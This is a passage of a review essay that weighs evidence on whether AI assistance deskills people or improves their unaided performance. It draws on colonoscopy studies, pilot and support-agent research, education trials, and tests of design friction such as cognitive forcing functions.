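The 25% fall in the odds in the American placement tests is equivalent to about 0.16 SD, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.32. This conversion, which isn't in the paper, uses a standard formula that multiplies the logarithm of the change in odds by about 0.55 (0.286 × 0.55). The result is close to the 0.2 SD in the Turkish trial and far below the 0.84 SD in mathematics in China.

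The American figure covers everyone who took the test, including students who never used AI, while the Chinese one covers only users. If half of the American students had used AI for practice and only they were affected, their average loss would be about 0.32 SD, still less than half the Chinese figure. For mathematics, a loss of a few tenths of an SD or less fits most of the evidence better than the Chinese estimate does.

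The two studies' results also seem to conflict on age. In the American data, time spent on word problems fell much more in high school than in middle school. In China, AI users lost 24% on monthly exams in grades 7 to 9 and 17% in grades 10 to 12. But the measures differ, and the American drop may be smaller in middle school because few students there used chatbots, even if those who did were badly affected. Chinese teachers told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and tighter restrictions on AI, whereas the American researchers think older students had more freedom. Supervision may therefore explain the age differences in both countries better than age itself.

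## Whether trained professionals lose skills

The school records cover people who were still learning, so they can't show what happens to a doctor, pilot or accountant who mastered the work years before AI arrived.

To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers have to give them comparable tests without AI before and after a period of using it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, suggests that never-skilling, in which a trainee never acquires the skill, is harder to see because tests for deterioration assume that people were competent to begin with. Researchers looking for never-skilling have to compare trainees who trained with AI to trainees at the same stage who trained without it.

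### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

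In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. For a separate randomised trial, the date determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

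The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and higher detection rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

| Colonoscopies | Detection rate before AI arrived | Detection rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI off, all 19 doctors | 28.4% of 795 | 22.4% of 648 |
| AI off, the 14 male doctors | 25.2% of 587 | 22.4% of 474 |
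| AI off, the 5 female doctors | 37.5% of 208 | 22.4% of 174 |
| AI on | – | 25.3% of 734 |

The adenoma detection rate fell at all four centres, and by 6 percentage points overall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. If the doctors had kept their earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising.

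Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. The study's design can't support that claim, because AI wasn't the only thing that changed that winter.

### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which might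 have shown whether they were rushing.

The patients in the two periods differed slightly. More of them were men in the second period (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, and they were slightly younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. In a statistical model that adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But the model could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

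The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. If nothing else had changed, they must have become so dependent in three months that they did worse even with the aid. A simpler explanation seems to be that something about the patients or the workload lowered detection both with and without AI, although the difference could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some of their ability to work without it.

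Much of the fall also comes from a few people. If the five female doctors had kept their earlier rate of 37.5%, the overall rate would have fallen by 2 points instead of 6, to about 26.4%. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) The men's fall could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups, and they point out that the centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, as they would if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance.

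Some objections are weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that there was no statistically significant fall in either the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy or the detection of advanced ones, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But the average number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the main result. The study was too small to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas stayed level at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies, so any growths the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous ones. The same paper mentions a randomised trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit from this type of AI. That doesn't rule out dependence, since people can rely on an aid that isn't helping them.

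The researchers' argument that the result wasn't just a change over time also counts against skill loss. They say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months, but then the doctors were also unlikely to lose those skills to AI in that time. A drop in effort is easier to believe. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, and an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Lost effort might return as soon as someone reminded the doctors to look harder, while a lost skill would take retraining, but nobody has tested which happened in Poland.

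In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and the field now needs trials to test whether the effect is real.

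### Three years in Japan

A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched patients with similar characteristics and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without. Fifty-three doctors performed the colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

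Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the AI was introduced got better at working without it. Those who had started below that level didn't change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. It contrasts this result with the Polish study, but wrongly says that skill loss there was worst among less experienced doctors. All the doctors in that study were veterans.

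The Japanese study covered a single centre and left out beginners, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the improvement. The better doctors might have kept improving anyway.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But doctors seldom miss so many invasive cancers, so the matching may have failed and left sicker patients in the group without AI. That would make comparisons between the two groups unreliable, though the trend over time among colonoscopies without AI could still be sound.

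Both results could be right. Doctors might look less carefully in the first months with a new system and recover later, or skilled doctors might learn something from the AI that others don't. The Japanese study was larger and longer than the Polish one, so it deserves at least as much weight in judging whether AI deskills doctors, even though the Polish study has had far more publicity.

### Radiology, other specialties and what staff fear

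Direct evidence from other fields of medicine is scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on diagnostic AI and appraised nine main studies in detail. Only the Polish study measured how well doctors kept a skill. That count is too low, because Sánchez chose the studies without a second reviewer and didn't aim to be exhaustive. The review omits, for example, the Japanese study and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a prospective trial of doctors with different levels of experience. But those studies also concern colonoscopy, not radiology or pathology.

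Most research in radiology measures how doctors perform with AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. The benefit to patients is large, but these results don't show how well the same radiologists would read scans if the system failed.

Even so, in a survey of US health workers that Lenharo cites, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked lung specialists similar questions about risk. These surveys show what people expect rather than what has happened to them. The pupils in the Turkish trial didn't notice that they had learned less, so health workers may also be wrong about whether they are losing skills.

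### Pilots and the ironies of automation

The worry is much older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Without practice, the operators get worse at the job, yet they take over only when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

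Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand. Their successors would lack that experience, but the plant could seem safe for years because it still relied on the first supervisors' skills, which nobody was replacing. By this reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

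Later studies of airline pilots show some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures.

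Pilots can also lose skill at flying by hand. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice mattered more than total experience. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a pilot can fly well enough to land safely and still be less precise than a colleague who flies by hand every day.

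Neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so the evidence for skill loss comes from differences between pilots or from weak performance on particular tasks. But lack of practice is a more convincing explanation here than in the Polish study, because these pilots had flown automated aircraft for much longer than three months. If thinking skills fade first, as Casner and colleagues' results suggest, a chatbot could be riskier than an autopilot, because people mostly hand over thinking to it.

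### Accountants and programmers

In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. Lenharo reports that when the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

These people had once known how to do the work, so this is a clearer case of deskilling than any in the school studies. But it is a case study with no test scores from before the automation, so we can't tell how much skill they lost or how common such losses are. The loss also wasn't obviously a mistake. A firm may sensibly let a skill go if software does the task well and the firm can regain the skill before the software disappears.

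The evidence is even weaker in software. Lenharo's article bases its claim that AI degrades software engineers' abilities on the trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers were learning something new.

### Support agents during AI outages

Workers who lose access to an AI tool don't always get worse at their jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

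When technical faults took the assistant offline, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gains were larger among those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. If the agents had let the assistant replace their own thinking, those who followed it most closely should have struggled most without it.

This evidence is useful because nobody chose when the faults would happen and the agents were doing their real job instead of taking a test. But the study measures the speed of chats, not the quality of the advice, and outages are too short to show the effects of a long time without practice. Many of the agents were also new, so the study is better evidence against never-skilling than against deskilling. It can't show that an expert with ten years' experience would keep a skill that the AI had taken over.

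The type of help may explain why these agents seem to have done better than the Polish doctors. The assistant was trained on the company's past chats, including those of its best agents, so a new agent saw dozens of examples a day of how a good colleague might answer. The colonoscopy system marks growths on the screen but doesn't teach the doctor how to find them.

### Trainees who may never learn

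Medical educators worry most about people at the start of their careers. In a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, Ke and colleagues described how AI could prevent trainees from becoming competent, a problem known as "never-skilling". Tyler Berzin had already used that term in *The Lancet* in October 2025, along with "mis-skilling", which means picking up an AI's errors. HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) quotes his article.

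*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes the three processes that Ke and colleagues propose. In the most direct one, the AI supplies the diagnosis, so the student never learns to work from symptoms to a cause. Students may also fail to learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, because judging an answer requires some of the knowledge they missed. Finally, they may lose the habit of monitoring their own reasoning and not notice when they are unsure.

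These processes could reinforce one another. A student who has never diagnosed pneumonia without help has little basis for doubting a chatbot that suggests it, and so has no reason to stop and think. Any of the three could happen while the student's work with AI looks excellent.

The argument is plausible, but *AI as Teammate* states that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. It describes Ke and colleagues' account as a conceptual model that draws on research outside medicine. The trials with pupils and programmers make the first process more credible, since participants learned less when AI did the work. But they used AI for minutes or weeks, while medical training lasts years and includes supervised practice and examinations, which could catch a gap before it became permanent. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, writes in *AI in Medical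 Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that the effect on learning depends on how and when teachers introduce AI.

Cottingham also mentions a report in which doctors training as radiologists made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. That counts against never-skilling only if they also made fewer errors without the AI. A convincing study would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI for a year or more, then have all of them read the same scans without it.

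### Supervising AI with a fading skill

Hospitals and companies often promise that a person will check what the AI does. If Bainbridge is right, this safeguard may weaken with use, because the person needs skill to spot the AI's mistakes but no longer gets the practice that maintained it. Cognitive surrender would make this worse, because someone who accepts answers without examining them misses practice in judging answers as well as producing them.

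There is good evidence that skill helps people catch an AI's errors, though even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

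People can also supervise AI badly by rejecting good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access either didn't get the right answers out of the model or didn't accept them, and neither is over-reliance.

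The evidence from pilots and accountants suggests that unused skills fade, and the colonoscopy results conflict. Evidence is lacking that disuse makes professionals miss more AI errors. To test this, researchers would have to give some professionals AI for a long period, keep others working without it, and then see which group caught more planted mistakes. None of the studies described here did that.

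Even if supervision does get weaker, the work as a whole may not become less safe:

errors that reach patients = errors the AI makes × share the supervisor misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and a doctor misses 40% of them, so 16 reach patients. If the doctor's skill fades and the share missed rises to 70%, 28 errors reach patients. But if a better AI makes 20 errors, the weakened doctor misses 14, fewer than the original 16. Skill loss is most dangerous when the AI stops working or is given a kind of case it handles badly, because patients then depend on the doctor's own skill.

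Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar dependence across whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. As AI replaces both, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. Fading skills would make this harder to reverse, because fewer people could check the systems or take the work back. But the argument doesn't depend on deskilling, since people who had kept every skill could still lose their influence if nobody needed them to use those skills.

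## When AI help improves unaided performance

Using AI can also leave people better at a task after they stop using it. For example, the customer-support agents kept working faster during AI outages, and several randomised trials have found gains. In most of these trials, the AI explained material or commented on people's own attempts.

### An ordinary chatbot and a fixed amount of time

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested an ordinary chatbot, so its results are the easiest to compare with the negative results. In the experiment, 211 Middlebury College undergraduates worked in proctored computer rooms. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which rooms could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o.

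Everyone then took a five-question test without AI or notes. About a week later, with no advance notice, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

| Work done without AI | Group without AI earlier | Group allowed AI earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 SD |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 SD |
| Essay a week later, out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 SD |

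On each test, the students who had been allowed AI got about 0.4 more questions right on average. The gain on the test a week later could be due to chance, since its plausible range is −0.01 to 0.44 SD. But only about two-thirds of the students allowed to use the ChatGPT account used it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. In the second session, proctors saw no violations and no student admitted any, so the later result is more trustworthy in that respect.

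The immediate gain on the test changed little between versions of the paper, from 0.25 SD in the March draft to 0.27 in July and 0.28 in October. The essay result varied more. In July the researchers reported little change in essay quality, but in October they reported improvements in both sessions.

Both groups worked for about 33 minutes. The group allowed to use AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. In Barcaui's trial, by contrast, students with ChatGPT studied for much less time than the others and did worse on the later test.

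A rough calculation suggests how both results could be true. The Middlebury students without AI could answer 30.6% of questions on their topic at the start and 50.0% a week later, a gain of 19.4 points. The students allowed AI gained another 3.9 points, or about 20% more in the same time. If learning rises in proportion to study time, they could have worked for 17% less time and still matched the students without AI (1 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.83). Barcaui's students with AI worked for 45% less time. The two trials used different tasks and tests, so this is only an illustration. Contractor and Reyes likewise caution against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning, because students outside a laboratory can use it to finish early.

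The gains also seemed to depend on what students asked for. Of those who used the chatbot, 61% never had it do the work for them and mostly asked for explanations. They scored 0.34 SD above the group without AI on the first test and 0.24 SD above it a week later. The 9% who only had it do the work scored 0.29 SD above the group without AI at first and 0.24 SD below it a week later. However, that 9% is only six or seven people, so their later result could easily be chance. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, as they did in the trials by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin.

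### Practising with an AI coach

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used AI to comment on people's own work. They asked 968 US adults to hold three four-minute text conversations, each time comforting a chatbot that played someone who had, for example, lost a job or learned that a relative had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. After the first and second conversations, one group got personal feedback from an AI coach. Another watched two videos of a human coach, lasting 92 seconds in total, a third got both kinds of help, and the fourth got none.

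The coach was silent during the conversations, so people had to choose their own words. A language model scored them on six habits, such as encouraging the other person to say more and not giving unwanted advice. The videos raised the overall score by 0.55 SD, the AI coach by 0.98 SD and the two together by 1.26 SD.

These effects are very large, but the coach gave feedback on the same habits that raised the scores, so people may partly have learned how to score well. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the scores differed by 5 points, the judges chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time. The coach's average effect was 2.9 points, which the researchers equate to judges choosing the higher-scoring conversation about two-thirds of the time. The curve they fitted to the judges' choices implies only about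 58%, so the improvement was probably real but would often be hard to notice.

The experiment took place in one sitting, and nobody tested whether people later comforted a friend any better. It also compared the coach mainly with no feedback, so it can't show whether the same comments from a person would have worked as well. A 90-second video had more than half the coach's effect.

Practice without feedback did very little. Only 2.9% of the people who got no help improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those with the AI coach. People also overrated their own performance. After 87% of the conversations, they said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" understanding, but the scoring model's ratings were that high in only 9% of cases. The AI coach could point out mistakes that people didn't see and so couldn't correct by trying harder.

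### Guided lessons in Sierra Leone

The largest of these trials, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's chatbot Gemini, in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their usual lessons, so both groups had the same amount of scheduled lesson time. Google preregistered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of trials, and an outside company wrote and ran the mathematics tests.

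Teachers planned each Gemini lesson and wrote opening prompts. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. The pupils' accounts allowed only Guided Learning, so they couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution.

The Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead after adjustment for earlier test scores, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.22 SD and could have been due to chance. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind.

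Google equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Typical progress in those countries is slow, which helps explain so large a figure for eight weeks. In this trial, pupils in the ordinary classes scored only 0.007 SD higher at the end of the term than at the start. Guided Learning therefore outperformed lessons that produced almost no measurable progress, and it might add less where ordinary teaching works well. In the Turkish trial, pupils with a guided tutor did no better in the exam than pupils with textbooks.

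The estimated effect also varied widely among pupils. It was about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but slightly negative in grade 7. Stronger pupils gained more. By Google's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained roughly 0.45 SD, while one who started that far below average gained about 0.06 SD. Contractor and Reyes mention a similar result for patent lawyers, in which working with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not junior ones. Among the support agents, however, the least experienced gained most while they had AI, so AI doesn't always favour people who already know more.

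The trial tested Gemini as part of a whole way of teaching. The Gemini classes also had devices, worked in pairs, followed a set lesson structure and had staff on site to fix technical problems. Google acknowledges this and says the teachers' part was as essential as the technology. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), a post on the Google DeepMind website, credits Gemini's questions with ensuring that the "cognitive heavy lifting remains with the student". The trial can't test that explanation, because pupils shared devices and the researchers couldn't link what each pupil asked to that pupil's test score.

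### When more effort doesn't help

A semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan describes, gives reason to doubt that effort always produces learning. If it doesn't, the best AI may not be the one that leaves people to do as much as possible. The researchers gave 329 students in an introductory design and programming course different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Directive feedback told them what to change, reflective prompts asked them to think about how to improve it, and a third version combined the two.

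The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with directive feedback as with reflective prompts. Feedback that combined the two led to the most revision, at 27.5%. Fan concludes that people can be given too much to do as well as too little, since many beginners didn't know how to turn a reflective question into a change.

But a student who revises by following an instruction may not learn how to improve the next piece alone, and the quality of students' work was similar with all three kinds of feedback. Fan includes this trial in the evidence that the form of help affects unassisted skill, but its results don't show that.

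*Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2026) later compared ways of delivering feedback, though without random assignment. When students had to decide whether to ask for AI help, they did so for only 1% of the pieces they drafted, so students in this course were mostly ignoring AI rather than over-relying on it. They revised far more when the system gave everyone feedback and asked them to select suggestions to act on.

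### What the reviews found

The economist David Deming (2026) began the year pessimistic about AI in education. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, published in November, Deming describes becoming more hopeful after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. The results were broadly positive in 49 studies, mixed or null in 16 and negative in 10.

Publication bias can skew a count of studies, because researchers may publish their successes and not their failures. Deming could confirm that 14 of the 75 studies were preregistered. Nine of those (64%) were positive, three were mixed or null, and two were negative. The positive share among all 75 was almost the same, at 65%, and Deming takes this as a sign that publication bias isn't a serious problem.

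That is only slightly reassuring. With 14 studies, a share of 64% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Preregistered studies can still go unpublished, and Deming could count only studies with public results. Counting studies also gives a small gain on a short quiz the same weight as a large gain on a final exam.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from a Stanford University team led by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, covers only research on schools. The team's collection held 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, of which the report identifies 52, or 3%, that could establish cause and effect. That number has risen quickly from the 20 that the AI Hub for Education, the project behind the collection, found for its March review. Five of the new studies of pupils took place in American schools, the first to do so. The March review had found mixed results when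 pupils used AI and more promising ones when teachers did. The team warns against applying the new findings broadly across American schools.

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, give higher figures. Fan cites one by Deng and colleagues that found an average gain from ChatGPT of 0.7 standard deviations (SD), and one on mathematics by Strohmaier and colleagues that found 0.42 SD, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. Strohmaier and colleagues warn of substantial publication bias, so the true average is probably lower. In another review of 56 studies, only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Riley notes in *The 50 Percent Problem* that a publisher retracted another prominent meta-analysis, which had reported huge gains, after it had drawn 400,000 views.

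Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. The mean effect was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. This average is the most relevant because it excludes scores people achieved while using AI. The effect is also respectable for education research. The median effect was 0.10 SD in a collection of 747 trials that used standardised tests, although short tests on material people have just studied tend to show larger effects.

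### Why the results differ

Many of the positive trials tested tools designed for teaching. The pupils in Sierra Leone had a guided tutor and a teacher who had planned the lesson, while those in the Chinese county mostly used a general chatbot to finish their homework unsupervised. Deming argues that this unsupervised use is now the norm, and the worst way to use AI. In a Brown University course that banned AI, students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on a supervised final. Many students had dropped the course before the final, and the exams may have differed in difficulty, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without AI use.

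Structured use of AI doesn't guarantee a gain, however. In a semester-long experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one section of an economics course used AI in a structured way and another didn't use it. The students with AI were more engaged and confident, but their exam scores were no different, according to the university's article *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. The AI section had only 29 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

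Other studies score work that people produced with help. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 354 undergraduates. Some got essay feedback from teaching assistants alone, and others got feedback that teaching assistants had written with AI suggestions. The AI-assisted feedback led to revisions that were 0.50 SD better. The students had the comments in front of them as they revised, so the result doesn't show that they would write a better first draft next time.

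A trial's result depends on the comparison group as well as the tool. Kumar and colleagues compared their coach with no feedback, which is easy to improve on. Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active learning in a university physics class, and Kreijkes and colleagues compared a chatbot with note-taking, which is also a good way to learn. An AI that works better than no feedback might work worse than active learning or note-taking, so two trials of the same chatbot can have opposite results without contradicting each other.

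### What usage records can't show

AI companies hold records of many more learners than any trial could recruit. Fan argues that these records still can't show whether people are gaining skill, because skill formation is a change in what someone can do alone:

skill formed = unassisted performance after using AI − unassisted performance before

The companies' records contain neither figure. If two students paste in the coat problem and receive the same explanation, their conversations look identical, even if only one of them could now solve a similar problem. Anthropic has classed about 57% of conversations with Claude as collaborative, but people can collaborate with a chatbot without learning anything. The records also come largely from skilled workers using abilities they already have, and only about one conversation in eight concerns coursework.

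Trials do measure the change in skill, but Fan notes that they rarely include more than about a thousand people and cover only particular settings. Companies can observe people using their existing stock of skill on a far larger scale than researchers can observe new skill forming. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap".

The ALEKS and Chinese records cover many students and include supervised tests, but they don't show what students asked an AI. Contractor and Reyes had conversations and test scores for about 70 students. Fan proposes collecting both on a much larger scale, by linking consenting users' chat records to independent tests and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt. People who agree to share their chats may use AI more carefully than others, so even a very large study might understate the harm.

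### Whether it depends on who does the thinking

A common summary of all this research is that AI helps when the learner does the thinking and harms when the AI does it. The best evidence comes from experiments that gave people the same AI tool but randomly steered some of them towards doing more themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six, by Gallegos and by Bastani, Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner, Franco and their colleagues:

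| Experiment | How it steered people | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hou | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | +0.22 SD |
| Bastani | A tutor that withheld answers | +0.18 SD |
| Kreijkes | Compulsory note-taking | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner | A tutor with built-in support | No detectable difference |
| Franco | Written guidance | No improvement |

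Four of the six support the summary. But the table compares steered with unsteered use of AI, not with working alone. In the Turkish trial, the gain of 0.18 SD only offset the harm from the plain chatbot.

The experiment by Franco and colleagues fits the summary least well. Their guidance led fewer students to paste questions straight into the chatbot, but exam scores didn't rise. Perhaps the change was too small to affect scores, or students who stopped pasting found other ways to avoid the work.

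Learners can pick up a good deal from seeing a competent answer, as students did when they studied the answer in the last hint of older tutoring software. The support agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely kept the largest gains when the AI failed. At Middlebury, the students with the highest scores on the first test had the AI explain some things and write others. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people without feedback did all the thinking themselves and hardly improved.

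The summary is more convincing if "the thinking" means the part of the task that the learner needs to practise and can nearly do. It would then make sense for AI to tell a beginner what is wrong with an essay and leave the beginner to fix it. But this version is harder to prove wrong, because the summary will fit any result if researchers decide which thinking mattered only after seeing who learned.

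No trial has tested this summary directly, because researchers can control who gets a chatbot but not how much each person thinks. They could get closer by giving everyone the same worked solution and the same total time, and randomly choosing who has to attempt the problem before seeing the solution. They would also need to record what each person worked out alone, then test everyone without AI some weeks later. If the people who had to attempt the problem first did more of the reasoning but learned no more than the others, that would be evidence against the summary.

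## Ways to reduce over-reliance

Measures against over-reliance can apply before someone asks the AI or while they read its reply. They can also be part of a product's design or the rules of a school or workplace. Most make work slower, less accurate or less convenient, and few trials have tested whether they leave people with more skill.

### Making people wait or try first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Before chatbots were common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on people receiving AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 9 of every 12 meals.

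In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation right away, sometimes with the AI's confidence score. In the forcing versions, they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

| Help | Right ingredient, all meals | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
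| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people with forcing also rejected some good advice. This inference is based on the last column, which isn't in the paper but is estimated from the other two.

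On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right. It would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower average accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point estimate is imprecise, and the calculation ignores anything people learn from thinking for themselves. Still, it suggests that friction becomes less worthwhile as AI improves, at least for people who only want the right answer.

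People tended to resist wrong advice best in the versions they liked and trusted least, though the dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the forcing versions 3.6 out of 5 on average and the others 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing versions more complex.

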